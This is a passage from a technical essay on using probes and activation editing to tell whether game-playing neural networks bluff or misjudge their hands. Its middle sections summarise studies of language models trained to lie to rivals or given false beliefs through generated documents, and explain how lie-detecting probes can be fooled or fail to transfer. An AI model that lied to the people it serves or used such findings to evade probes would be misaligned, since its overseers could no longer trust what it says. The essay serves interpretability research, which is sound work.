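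Random labels have to be attached to something that recurs, as words do, so that the probe can apply what it learned to the test games. In poker, one could give each betting sequence a random "opponent's card". Another option is to shuffle the real labels, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does in one of its controls. Its probes predict whether a language model will succeed on a question, and since success rates differ between positions in the text, a probe might only be detecting the position. The control therefore shuffles labels among states at the same position.

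A poker version could shuffle the opponents' cards among all deals in which the network held the same cards and the same cards were on the table. A probe trained on the shuffled deals could still learn which cards the opponent can't hold, but it could learn nothing from the betting. Shuffling only among deals that also had the same betting would be pointless, because the network's input is the same in all of them.

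Pimentel and colleagues dispute the reasoning behind control tasks. They argue that if the aim is to measure information, a probe learning the task is no different from the activations encoding the answer, so researchers should use the best probe they can find. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that scores on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read an untrained network instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and the probe isn't always the cause of low selectivity. An untrained copy of the network is also a useful comparison without a control task, and *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) includes one for probes of a model of the board game Othello.

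Pimentel and colleagues are right about measuring information, but judging whether a bet was a bluff requires knowing what the rest of the network could have acted on. Linear probes are better suited to that question. As Sobotka and colleagues point out, each later component of a language model begins by applying a linear map to the activations, so the next component can use anything a linear probe can read. A large MLP probe might instead infer the opponent's likely cards from a stored record of the betting, even if the network itself never made that inference.

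### How well could a perfect estimate do?

The last comparison is with the posterior. The probe's average log loss can't be lower than the posterior's, because no estimate based on what the network has observed can do better. In Kuhn poker we can calculate the posterior exactly. If the second player holds the Queen, the first player is equally likely to hold the King or the Jack before acting, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose the first player bets half of their Kings and a sixth of their Jacks. They then bet a third of the time and check two-thirds of the time, and the chance that they hold the King is 0.75 after a bet and 0.375 after a check.

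When the chance of a King is *p*, the remaining uncertainty is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

or 0.811 bits after a bet and 0.954 bits after a check. On average it is

⅓ × 0.811 + ⅔ × 0.954 = 0.907 bits.

A perfect estimate therefore gains only 0.093 bits over card counting. If the probe had to name the opponent's card, it would at best be right two-thirds of the time, by saying King after a bet and Jack after a check. A score of 67% therefore doesn't mean the estimate is poor.

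The ceiling depends on the opponent's strategy. The table shows it for three of the first player's equilibrium strategies. In each, the first player bets the King three times as often as the Jack.

| How often the first player bets a Jack | Remaining uncertainty | Gain over card counting | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 bit | 0 | 50% |
| 1/6 of the time | 0.907 bits | 0.093 bits | 67% |
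| 1/3 of the time | 0.541 bits | 0.459 bits | 83% |

If the first player never bets, there is nothing to infer from their play, so a probe that fails to beat card counting is not evidence against the network. In the last row, the first player bets every King, so a check proves that they have the Jack.

Small gains also take many hands to measure. With the strategy in the middle row, the measured gain of a perfect estimate has a standard error of about 0.05 bits over 100 test hands, more than half the gain itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 bits takes about 10,000 hands.

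Kuhn poker makes the ceiling easy to calculate but is too simple to show whether a network makes inferences. The posterior depends on the player's own card and the opponent's action, whose effects add on a logarithmic scale. A linear probe that chooses among the three cards can therefore reach the ceiling from the raw input, and no network could do better. In larger games, what a bet implies depends on the cards on the table and the earlier betting, so a network can improve more on the raw input.

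In those games the exact posterior usually can't be computed, but researchers can estimate the ceiling by training a large network to predict the hidden cards from the full history. The belief networks that Sokota and colleagues trained for Stratego and Hanabi could serve this purpose. Their Hanabi belief network had about 7 million parameters, compared with 5.9 million for the network that chose the moves. Such a network will usually be somewhat less accurate than the exact posterior, so a probe that matches it may still be below the true ceiling.

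### A rummy network and its opponent's hand

*IRumAI* (Mohan, 2026) describes a probe of this kind on a network that plays Indian rummy. Each of the two players holds 13 cards and tries to arrange them into sequences and sets. On each turn, a player takes either the top card of a face-up pile or an unseen card from the deck, then discards one. The network has about 580,000 parameters and does no search. It first learned to imitate games played by a strong hand-written program, then trained with PPO against two weaker ones. It beat the strong program in 53.9% of games.

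Mohan recorded the 256 activations of the network's last shared layer at every decision in 6,000 games, 2,000 against each of three hand-written programs. A linear probe trained on the activations from 80% of the games predicted the opponent's hand in the rest.

| Prediction | AUC | Top-13 recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.500 | 24.9% |
| Card counting | 0.710 | 37.3% |
| Linear probe | 0.744 | 47.2% |

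The 13 cards the probe ranked highest included about 6.1 of the opponent's cards on average, compared with 4.8 for card counting. Mohan concludes that the network implicitly models the opponent's hand, using evidence such as which cards the opponent took and discarded.

The result shows that the activations contain information about the opponent's hand beyond what card counting gives, but the network may not have had to infer it. The network's input lists every card the opponent has taken from the face-up pile, and any of these cards that the opponent has not since discarded must be in their hand. The baseline, as Mohan describes it, spreads probability evenly over all cards not known to be elsewhere, so it appears to treat a card the opponent visibly took like any card that nobody has seen.

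By a rough calculation, remembering three cards that the opponent took from the face-up pile and still holds would give almost exactly the probe's recall. A recall of 37.3% is what card counting would achieve with about 35 possible cards, since 13/35 is 37.1%. A program that remembered the three cards and guessed the other ten at random would get the three right, plus on average 10 × 10/32, or 3.1, of the others, for a recall of 47.1%. With two remembered cards, recall would be 43.6%. Two would be enough to exceed the probe's gain in AUC, since they would add about 0.043 and the probe added 0.034.

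Memory of such cards could account for the whole gain, but Mohan doesn't report how many of them the opponents usually held, so this isn't proof that it does. A remembered card is still an estimate in the sense used here, and an accurate one, but it requires no interpretation of the opponent's behaviour. Poker has no equivalent, because a player never sees an opponent pick up a known card.

Mohan doesn't report a probe of the raw input, which would be the natural check. The input has 527 numbers, so a linear probe for 52 cards would need only about 27,000 weights. One could also score the probe only on cards that the opponent hasn't visibly taken. An opponent who takes the seven of hearts is more likely to hold the six or eight of hearts, or another seven, and a network that had learned this should still beat card counting on those cards. This test would still need the raw-input comparison,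 because a linear probe could learn from the input alone that a visible seven makes a hidden eight more likely.

It is also unclear which part of the training produced the information. The program that the network first imitated keeps track of the opponent's draws and discards, so the network might have learned to do this from imitation rather than from reward. Mohan trained another version without imitation, and it eventually played about as well. Probing that version would show whether reward alone is enough. One could also estimate the ceiling, because the opponents are fixed programs and can be used to generate as many games as a large belief network needs.

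### A network that predicts records of poker hands

In the closest study of poker itself, *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues trained an 87-million-parameter transformer on text records of more than two million hands of six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The transformer's design was based on GPT-2, an early language model. Simulated players generated the hands, each using an estimate of its chance of winning and a randomly chosen style, which included how often it bluffed.

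This network was trained to fill in missing parts of the records, not to win chips, so when it predicts a bluff, it is predicting what one of the simulated players would do. Its training more directly encourages it to represent hidden cards than training on reward would, because the records include players' cards and correctly guessing a missing card improves its score. So even clear evidence of beliefs in this network wouldn't show that training on reward produces them.

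Kamel and colleagues first decoded hand rank (a pair, two pairs and so on). They did not decode the opponents' cards. On hands that neither the network nor the probes were trained on, a linear probe was right about 80% of the time and an MLP about 98%. The researchers limited the number of examples of common hands so that a probe couldn't do well by always guessing the most common one. They had too few straights and flushes to test those.

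The player's own cards and the cards on the table fully determine hand rank. The MLP already reached 98% on the network's first layer, where the activations have undergone little processing. The network may compute hand rank early, or the MLP may compute it from the cards. Hewitt and Liang's results give some reason to suspect the MLP, and the study included neither a control task nor a probe of the raw input to distinguish the two explanations.

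The second target was equity, a player's chance of winning the hand, which is closer to what a bluffer needs to know. Kamel and colleagues hid everyone's cards except one player's and trained an MLP probe to predict that player's equity, as estimated by simulation. The predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated values, so they explained about 35% of the variation. The information was strongest in the early layers and faded in the later ones. If the simulations dealt the opponents random cards, as simple equity calculations do, equity depends only on the visible cards and the number of opponents. The probe would then show that the network represents how strong a hand is in general, but not that it updates this estimate after an opponent raises.

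Kamel and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect linear probes to work. If *b*(*s*) is the probability that the game is in hidden state *s*, the probability of a future event *F* is

P(*F*) = Σₛ *b*(*s*) *v*(*s*),

where *v*(*s*) is the probability of *F* in state *s*. Predictions are therefore a linear function of beliefs. But a probe has to go in the other direction, from a network that makes good predictions to the beliefs behind them, and the formula doesn't guarantee that those beliefs are present in the activations in linear form, or at all. For hand rank, the linear probe in fact did much worse than the MLP.

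### Probes in other games

Sobotka and colleagues decoded opponents' cards in an enlarged Kuhn poker with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. The players were language models that got the rules and the betting so far only from a prompt. Linear probes predicted an opponent's secret card better than random guessing and better than always naming the most common card. With 20 cards, those baselines perform close to card counting, which rules out only the player's own card. The main text reports raw-input results for opponents' strategies and types and for the equilibrium, but not for the secret card.

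They also checked whether the decoded estimates changed correctly during a hand, by correlating the decoded changes with those Bayes' rule required. In poker, this correlation fell to less than half of its initial value by the third turn. This test is stricter than a single score over all decisions, because a probe can score well on average while its estimates respond to the wrong evidence.

In *SkyNet*, Haile (2026) used linear probes on two programs that play the card game Skyjo to predict the total value of the opponent's face-down cards. The data were 44,179 decisions from 150 games. Both programs combine a learned model of the game with search, so neither is model-free. Haile scored the probes by *R*², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Probes on the standard program never scored above zero. Probes on a version that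 also learned to predict the winner and the players' final ranks scored 0.168.

The score of 0.168 may not show that predicting outcomes leads a network to keep track of the opponent's cards, because it could reflect only a rough count of the face-down ones. In Skyjo, players don't know their own face-down cards, so the opponent's moves can't reveal them, and the posterior is the same as the card-counting baseline. The average card in the deck is worth about 5.1 points, and multiplying that by the number of face-down cards already gives a good estimate of their total value. If the count varied evenly from 0 to 10, this estimate would have an *R*² of about 0.74.

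Skyjo also illustrates the difference between having information and making it easy to read. The second program scored above zero only after a step that adds a label for the player whose prospects it is evaluating. The label contains no information about the cards, but it may help a linear probe tell which cards are the opponent's.

In the cooperative game Yōkai, players look at some of the face-down cards and move cards to group them by colour. They can infer the colours of other cards from their partners' moves. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained with three reinforcement learning methods had weaker representations of the hidden colours when they played with partners from separate training runs than with partners from their own run. This fits the earlier point that an estimate learned in self-play reflects how the training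 partners behaved. It also means a probe's score depends on which partners are in the test games.

None of these studies tests a strong model-free network in a game built around bluffing, and no one seems to have published a probe of hidden cards or pieces in AlphaHoldem or DeepNash. The raw-input comparison would be especially important for DeepNash, because Perolat and colleagues put a card-counting table in its input. A probe would have to predict the enemy pieces better than that table does, and better than a similar probe trained on the table and the last 40 moves.

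The move network of Ataraxos may be an easier place to start. Sokota and colleagues already have a belief network trained on the finished player's own games, which gives an estimate of the best achievable accuracy against the relevant opponents. A linear probe of the move network could then be compared with card counting as a baseline and the belief network as a ceiling.

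## Can a probe miss a distorted belief?

A probe trained on the opponent's real cards learns to predict those cards as well as the activations allow. Nothing in its training favours the estimate the network acts on. If a network contains an accurate estimate of the cards that has no effect on its bets and a distorted one that causes them, the probe will find the accurate one, and a bet based on a mistaken belief will look like a bluff.

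### A network with two numbers

Suppose a toy network computes two numbers at each decision. The first, *x*, is the correct probability that its hand is the best. The second, *y*, is another estimate of that probability, but it is too high for weak hands. The network bets whenever *y* is above 0.5 and makes no use of *x*. It meets four situations equally often:

| Situation | *x* (accurate) | *y* (operative) | Action |
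|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hand, passive opponent | 0.9 | 0.9 | Bets |
| Strong hand, aggressive opponent | 0.7 | 0.7 | Bets |
| Weak hand, passive opponent | 0.3 | 0.7 | Bets |
| Weak hand, aggressive opponent | 0.1 | 0.4 | Checks |

Researchers now train a probe to predict whether the hand really was the best, using a weighted sum of *x* and *y*. With enough games, the probe that minimises the squared error puts a weight of 1 on *x* and 0 on *y*, because *y* adds no information about the cards once *x* is known. When the network bets a weak hand against a passive opponent, the probe outputs 0.3, the value of *x*. An analyst would conclude that the network had an accurate estimate and was bluffing, but it bet because *y* was 0.7 and would have checked if it had used *x*.

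A researcher who chose the more accurate of the two numbers would pick *x*, which the network doesn't use. The average squared error is 0.15 for *x* and about 0.21 for *y*.

Part of the problem remains even if the network has no accurate estimate. A probe that can read only *y* gives about 0.54 for the same bet, because it has learned that middling values of *y* are often too high. If *y* were too high by exactly 0.2 in every situation, the probe would subtract 0.2 and output the correct probability. The network would still be betting on the wrong number, because the correction would be only in the probe.

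Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare this to forecasting stock prices by reversing every prediction of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts can be right, and they are based entirely on what the uncle said, but they don't represent his beliefs, because he buys stocks according to his own predictions.

Experiments on language models show that a probe's results depend on its training labels. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on generated documents that asserted false claims, for example that people usually bake cakes at 450°F. The models often applied these claims in related tasks and defended them in debates. A probe trained only on unrelated general knowledge classified most of the implanted claims as true. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers also gave the probes correct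 labels for other implanted claims. These probes classified most of the falsehoods as false, but still classified the most plausible ones as true.

A poker probe trained on the real cards resembles the stricter test, since its labels come from the world rather than the network. Slocum and colleagues warn that even if probes can separate the implanted falsehoods from real facts, this doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods. The probes may have used side effects of the training documents, which contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

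### Training the probe where there is no reason to bluff

Researchers could instead train the probe on positions where the network has no reason to bluff, freeze it, and apply it to positions where it does. In poker, they might train it on final calls and apply it to bets with weak hands. If the network's operative estimate is accurate on final calls, the probe has no error to correct there. If the frozen probe's estimates for the weak hands are then much higher than the posterior, the network may be overrating those hands.

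Suppose the researchers train the probe on the toy network using only strong hands, where *x* and *y* are equal. Any two weights that add up to 1 then fit perfectly, so the training data cannot determine which pair is right. On the weak-hand bet, the probe could output 0.3 if all the weight is on *x*, 0.7 if it is all on *y*, or 0.5 if a standard penalty on large weights splits it evenly.

Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar failure in probes for truth. They trained probes on the activations of LLaMA 30b, a language model, to classify simple statements as true or false. Probes trained on other topics were right about 81–83% of the time on scientific facts. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37–41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies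 to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%. They conclude that the original probes had probably learned something that accompanies truth in sentences without negation.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the change from honest to strategic contexts directly, using a game. A language model learns from its prompt whether a secret bit is 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on this game with rewards until it answered every rival falsely, then fitted probes to predict the true bit from its activations.

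At the final layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. It almost always ranked the two values of the bit the wrong way round, as if the model believed the opposite of the truth. But a probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the true bit.

When the model talks to an ally, the true bit and the answer it is supposed to give are always the same. A probe trained on these conversations may therefore be detecting the answer, which is the opposite of the truth when the model talks to a rival. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing, and normal validation doesn't detect it. For one version of the prompt, two probes were both perfect on held-out conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

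The same confusion could easily arise in poker. On final calls, a competent network mostly puts chips in when it is ahead and folds when it is behind. A probe meant to detect that the hand is ahead could instead detect that the network is about to put chips in. It would then indicate a strong hand on a bluff, and a bluffing network with an accurate belief about its cards would appear to have overrated them. A probe trained on the real cards in every position makes the opposite error.

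Training on both kinds of position would separate the hand from the action, as it separated the bit from the answer in Jayabahu's experiment. But the bluffing positions need labels, and if those labels are the real cards, the probe could again read an accurate estimate that the network doesn't use.

A frozen probe can also fail because the activations differ from those it was trained on. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, the prompt gave two quantities and a rule, and the model had to work out the bit. Probes trained on the original game scored as low as 0.282 on these prompts, while new probes trained on the prompts themselves reached 1.000. In poker, researchers could check for this problem by also applying the frozen probe to strong-hand bets in the same positions. If its estimates shifted just as far from the posterior there, the change of position would probably be the cause, rather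 than an overrated weak hand.

Probes sometimes do transfer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. Probes trained on Alice's prompts mostly still gave the correct answer on Bob's, especially in the middle layers. The best method closed 89% of the gap between following Bob's errors and following the truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple facts did better on exam questions than probes trained on the exam questions.

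But the probes that Mallen and colleagues trained succeeded by reading information that the models' answers did not follow. This is the right result for someone looking for hidden knowledge. It also means that a probe can transfer very well and still be reading the equivalent of *x*, which is a problem for someone asking why a network made a bet.

Detection also seems to depend on how the dishonest behaviour arose. In *"Did you lie?"*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared models prompted to lie with models trained to lie. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones, where guessing scores 0.50. Bluffs learned in self-play are closer to the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues also point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green might be lying, might sincerely believe it,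 or might have learned a reflex. A bet with a weak hand has the same three possible explanations.

All of these studies concern statements, and a bet doesn't state anything. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) shows that some language models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false, and criticises lie detectors for assuming that all deception is lying. A poker probe has to predict cards or chances of winning, so it could transfer better or worse than a probe for truth.

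### Changing the network's own cards

A second approach keeps the public history of the hand fixed and changes only the network's own cards. The opponent can't see those cards, so the opponent's actions contain no evidence about them. The network's estimate of the opponent's hand should therefore change only through card removal (the opponent can't hold a card that the network holds).

In a two-player game with randomly dealt hands, this gives an exact test. Let *u* and *v* be two hands the opponent could have, *m* the network's own hand, and *H* the public history. If *m* shares no card with *u* or *v*, then

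P(*u* | *m*, *H*) / P(*v* | *m*, *H*) = *L*(*u*) / *L*(*v*),

where *L* is the probability that the opponent would have acted as they did with that hand. The right-hand side doesn't contain *m*. Suppose an opponent in Texas hold'em is twice as likely to have raised with the aces of spades and hearts as with the seven and six of clubs. The two aces should then be twice as likely as the seven and six, whether the network holds a pair of kings or a three and a two. If the aces become relatively less likely when the network's hand is weak, its estimate of the opponent depends on its own hand in a way that the evidence doesn't justify.

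Experimenters must calculate the effects of card removal before looking for such errors, because those effects can be large. If the network holds one ace, the opponent can have only three of the six possible pairs of aces. Under the equilibrium strategies for Kuhn poker described earlier, a first player who bets should expect a fold a third of the time with the Jack and five-sixths of the time with the King, a difference due entirely to card removal. Kuhn poker is too small for the ratio test, because for any two different cards the first player might hold, there is only one card that the opponent could hold in both cases.

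Stratego suits the test better because each side has its own set of pieces, so there is no equivalent of card removal. If experimenters swap two of DeepNash's unrevealed pieces, its estimate of the enemy's pieces shouldn't change. The swap would have to be consistent with the move history, so experimenters couldn't swap a Bomb with a piece that has moved.

The test still needs a way to read the network's estimate. A probe trained on the real cards would tend to remove the error the test is meant to detect, since the correct ratios don't depend on the network's hand. Training the probe only on strong hands and applying it to weak ones avoids this, but brings back the problems of transfer. The probe might also respond directly to the network's representation of its own cards, which would look like a distorted estimate of the opponent's cards.

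Researchers can ask a language model what it believes instead of using a probe. Sobotka and colleagues asked their poker-playing models which card an opponent most likely held. Researchers could run the test by changing only the model's own card in the prompt. But the model's answer might not match the estimate behind its bet, just as people's stated beliefs don't always match the ones they act on.

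Some combinations of cards and history will also be absent from the network's training. If it never raises with a three and a two, its training won't include a history in which it did. Experimenters can avoid this problem by testing decisions that come before the network has acted, or by using hands that it usually plays the same way up to the decision being tested.

Even a perfect version of the test would miss some errors. A network would pass if it underrated every opponent equally, whatever its own cards were. It would also pass if it estimated the opponent's hand correctly but misjudged how its own hand compared, like the player who mistakes a Jack for a King.

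### Comparing predicted and actual results

The value head's prediction needs no probe, because it is already an output in units of expected reward. Researchers can compare it with the rewards the network later receives, separately for weak and strong hands. At equilibrium in Kuhn poker, the first player loses one chip on average with a Jack, so a value head that consistently predicts −0.6 there overrates that position by 0.4 chips.

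The hands have to be separated because errors can cancel out. The King is worth about 1.17 chips to the first player. A value head that predicted −0.6 for the Jack and 0.77 for the King would be wrong about both hands but right on average.

In Kuhn poker the comparison takes little data. A bet with the Jack wins one chip a third of the time and loses two chips otherwise, so over 200 such bets the average result has a standard error of about 0.1 chips. Larger games have a wider range of results and need more hands. *VinePPO* (2024) reports a more thorough check on language models trained to solve reasoning problems. It estimated the true value of each step by continuing from it 256 times and averaging the results. By this measure, the value network often rated bad steps as good.

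Different errors can produce a prediction of −0.6. If *f* is the chance of a fold, a bet with the Jack is worth 3*f* − 2 chips. A network that knows it has the Jack but expects a fold 47% of the time, instead of 33%, would value the bet at −0.6. So would a network that expects the right number of folds but gives its Jack a 15% chance of being a King. The first network is bluffing and expects too many folds, while the second is overrating its hand. Positions in which the opponent can't fold would help to separate the two errors.

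The researchers must also compare predictions and results that cover the same actions. A value head usually predicts the average result over all the actions the policy might take, so results after a bet can differ from even a perfect prediction. In the earlier example with an entropy term, betting the Jack was worth −1.1 chips, checking was worth −1, and the policy bet 12% of the time, so an accurate value head would predict about −1.01. Looking only at the hands in which the network bet would give an average result of −1.1 and wrongly suggest that the prediction was too high. The researchers should include every hand with a Jack in that position, or use a network that predicts a separate value for each action.

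The reward used in training can cause another false alarm. In Mohan's rummy program, players earned extra reward equal to the reduction in their unmatched cards' points, divided by 130. A player who starts with 65 such points, then matches every card and wins, gets about 0.5 on top of the reward for winning. The value head learned to predict this combined total, so comparing its output with wins and losses alone would make accurate predictions look wrong.

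### Does the policy use the value head's estimate?

If the value head overrates a Jack, the policy doesn't necessarily overrate it too. DeepNash, AlphaHoldem and Mohan's program are all actor-critic systems, in which the policy is the actor and the value head is the critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as a "learned measuring instrument" and not a second agent. Training makes an action more likely if its result was better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it was worse. In a network that doesn't search, the policy alone chooses actions during play, so deleting the value head after training wouldn't change the network's moves.

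The policy can even learn correctly from a critic that is wrong. Suppose the critic predicts −0.6 for the Jack, when betting and checking are both worth −1. Both actions then look 0.4 chips worse than expected. Training pushes both probabilities down, but they have to add up to 1, so on average the pushes cancel. In general, if *b* is the critic's prediction for a position, its average effect on the policy's weights is

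*b* Σₐ π(*a*) ∇log π(*a*) = *b* ∇Σₐ π(*a*) = 0,

where π(*a*) is the probability of action *a* and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their total has no direction of change. As *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (2016) puts it, the policy gradient is unbiased "no matter what baseline is used". A critic used in this way affects how noisy the learning is, but not its average direction.

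This result holds only when training scores each action by the actual outcome. Many programs partly replace the outcome with the critic's predictions for later positions, so the critic's errors can mislead the policy. Noise alone can also harm the policy. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a simulated robot task in which PPO failed completely when its value network was poorly trained. A large error in the value head is therefore some reason to suspect the policy, but the policy may not share the error.

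How far the actor and critic share an estimate depends partly on the design. If they are separate networks, an error in one need not appear in the other. In Mohan's program, they share all but their output layers. The activations that Mohan probed feed both outputs, so the policy might share the critic's errors. But the information about the opponent's hand could equally be there because it helps predict the result, with little effect on which card the program discards.

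Some critics can't reveal the policy's estimate of the opponent's hidden information. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the critic receives hidden information during training while the policy receives only its own player's information. In Kuhn poker with *a* = 1/6, such a critic should value the first player's Jack at about −1.17 against a King and −0.83 against a Queen. Because the critic is given the opponent's card, its values could be perfectly accurate even if the policy's estimate of that card were badly wrong.

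Ataraxos differs because its search compares possible moves by averaging the network's value predictions. If those predictions were too high after a risky advance with a weak piece, the search would make that advance more likely. Sokota and colleagues plot the predicted chance of winning throughout each game against Niemeijer, but they don't separately compare predictions with results for bluffs.

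No one appears to have used any of these three methods to tell bluffs from mistakes in a game-playing agent trained by self-play. Mohan's probe comes closest, but it used the real cards as labels and combined all types of position. The agents in *AlphaExploitem* (2026), whose architecture is based on AlphaHoldem's, would be a convenient place to start. They learned Kuhn poker and the slightly larger Leduc hold'em with PPO and self-play. Both games are small enough for researchers to calculate the posterior and the value of every bet exactly, so they could measure any distortion instead of estimating it.

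## How can one tell whether a decoded estimate drives the bet?

A network uses an estimate if changing it inside the network changes the action in the way that what it represents would lead one to expect. In the toy network with two estimates of its chance of winning, a probe finds the accurate one, *x*, but the bet depends on the other, *y*. Changing *x* alone would have no effect, while lowering *y* alone from 0.7 to 0.4 would turn the bet on the weak hand into a check. Researchers can attempt a similar test in a real network by editing its activations.

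Editing takes more care than probing, so some researchers only check whether a probe's results agree with how the network plays.

### Comparing a probe with behaviour

Lovering, Forde and colleagues did this in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* with a version of AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with search, trained to play Hex. Two players take turns filling six-sided cells, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges. Hex has no hidden information, but it has standard patterns that are easy to define and test. In a bridge, for example, two of a player's pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other and the pieces are connected.

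For each pattern, Lovering and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise it from the network's activations on 2,500 boards. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information but destroyed its meaning in Hex. They also built 100 positions per pattern in which the program would win if it used the pattern correctly and lose otherwise. By the end of training, the program used all the connecting patterns to win, and the probes generally did better than the controls.

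However, the program began to do better on the playing tests about halfway through training, before the probes improved. Lovering and colleagues think that the search found the patterns first and that the network learned them later by imitating the search's choices. The program also never fully learned to avoid dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. It still filled them in 25% of the tests. This doesn't prove that it failed to recognise them, because a wasted move doesn't affect the result of a game that is already decided.

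Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether failing to recognise a pattern on a given board leads to failing to use it. Training could improve both. A poker network might get better at choosing when to bluff while the opponent's cards become easier to decode, without one depending on the other.

### Three ways to edit an estimate

The simplest edit is steering, which means adding a probe's direction to the activations. If *h* is the list of activations, *d* a direction of length 1, and *α* the strength of the push, then

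*h*′ = *h* + *αd*.

If the direction represents "the opponent will fold", a positive *α* should make the network act as if a fold were more likely. But any push may disturb a network, so researchers should compare the effect with that of pushes of the same length in random directions. In two of the five networks that Allchin edited, the probe's direction did no better than random ones.

Researchers can also remove the information and see whether the behaviour changes. Removing a single direction gives

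*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*.

A probe that reads only *d* then gives the same answer for every hand, but a new probe may find the same information along another direction. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train a probe, remove its direction, train another, and repeat until linear probes fail. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, does this in one calculation by finding the smallest average change after which no linear probe can beat a constant guess. A nonlinear probe or a later layer of the network may still recover the information.

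Removal also needs a random control, which must subtract a random vector of the same length as the one the researchers removed. Just removing a random direction may change *h* much less. In a layer with 512 activations, a random direction accounts on average for 1/512 of the squared length of *h*, while a probe's direction may account for much more.

The third method, patching, copies activations from one hand into another. Suppose the network has the same weak cards in hands A and B, but the opponent's betting suggests a likely fold only in B. If every later calculation depends on a single layer, copying that whole layer from B into A will always produce B's action, so it shows nothing about the estimate. Researchers can instead copy only the part along *d*:

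*h*ᴀ′ = *h*ᴀ + ((*h*ʙ − *h*ᴀ) · *d*)*d*.

If *d* carries the estimate that drives the bet, the network should now play hand A as if a fold were as likely as in B. Moving the activations the same distance in a random direction should not have this effect. Patching from a third hand with the same chance of a fold as A, but a different pot or different betting, should not have it either. An advantage of patching over steering is that the new value along *d* comes from a real hand.

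### What each edit should do to a bluff

The two networks described earlier both bet 100 chips into a pot of 100 with the same hopeless hand. The bluffing network estimates the chance of a fold, *f*, at 0.6 and its chance of winning if called, *q*, at 0. The network that overrates its hand estimates *f* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.6.

If researchers lower *f* to 0 in both networks, the bluffing network should value betting at −100 and check. The other network should value betting at 80 and checking at 60, so it should still bet. If they lower *q* to 0 instead, nothing changes for the bluffing network, but the other network should value betting at −60 and check. A trained response should stay the same after either edit, even if a probe can decode *f* and *q* from the same activations.

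| Edit | Bluff on an accurate estimate | Honest bet on an overrated hand | Trained response, no operative estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the estimated chance of a fold to 0 | Checks | Bets | Bets |
| Lower the estimated chance of winning a called bet to 0 | Bets | Checks | Bets |

Raising *f* is also a useful test. A network that gives up with a hopeless hand because it estimates a 0.4 chance of a fold should start to bluff when researchers raise that estimate to 0.6, since the value of the bet goes from −20 to 20 chips.

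These edits resemble the behavioural tests in which the opponent can't fold or the network is told that its hand is behind. They don't depend on the network registering a new rule or an unfamiliar input, but they need a direction that changes one estimate without changing the other.

The effect of raising the network's estimate of the opponent's hand is harder to predict. In Kuhn poker, a first player with the Jack breaks even on a bet when it puts the chance of facing a King at 0.5 and knows how often a Queen calls. Raising the estimated chance of a King to 0.6 should stop the bluff, and lowering it to 0.4 should make the player bet every time. In larger games, a bluff gains most from hands that are better than the bettor's but will fold. So raising the opponent's estimated hand from hopeless to mediocre can make a bluff more attractive, while raising it from mediocre to excellent makes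 it less attractive. Researchers need to work out the response they expect in each position before they make the edit.

If a network learned the chance of a fold directly from experience, editing its estimate of the opponent's cards may not change its bet, even if it is bluffing on an accurate estimate of that chance. Researchers should therefore also edit the estimated chance of a fold.

### The board inside an Othello model

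The best-known edits of this kind come from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip any enemy discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, on lists of moves from randomly played games, and it learned to predict legal next moves. They gave it no rules or description of a board, but nonlinear probes could decode the contents of the squares from its activations. When they edited the activations until the probes decoded a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the new board, including some that were illegal on the real one. This worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

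The first linear probes, trained to classify each square of the Othello board as black, white or empty, were right about 75% of the time, compared with 62% for guessing the most likely answer for each square and turn. Accuracy rose to 99.6% when Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the other player. A poker probe could fail for the same reason if it is trained to predict which cards the opponent holds, but the network represents whether the opponent's hand beats its own.

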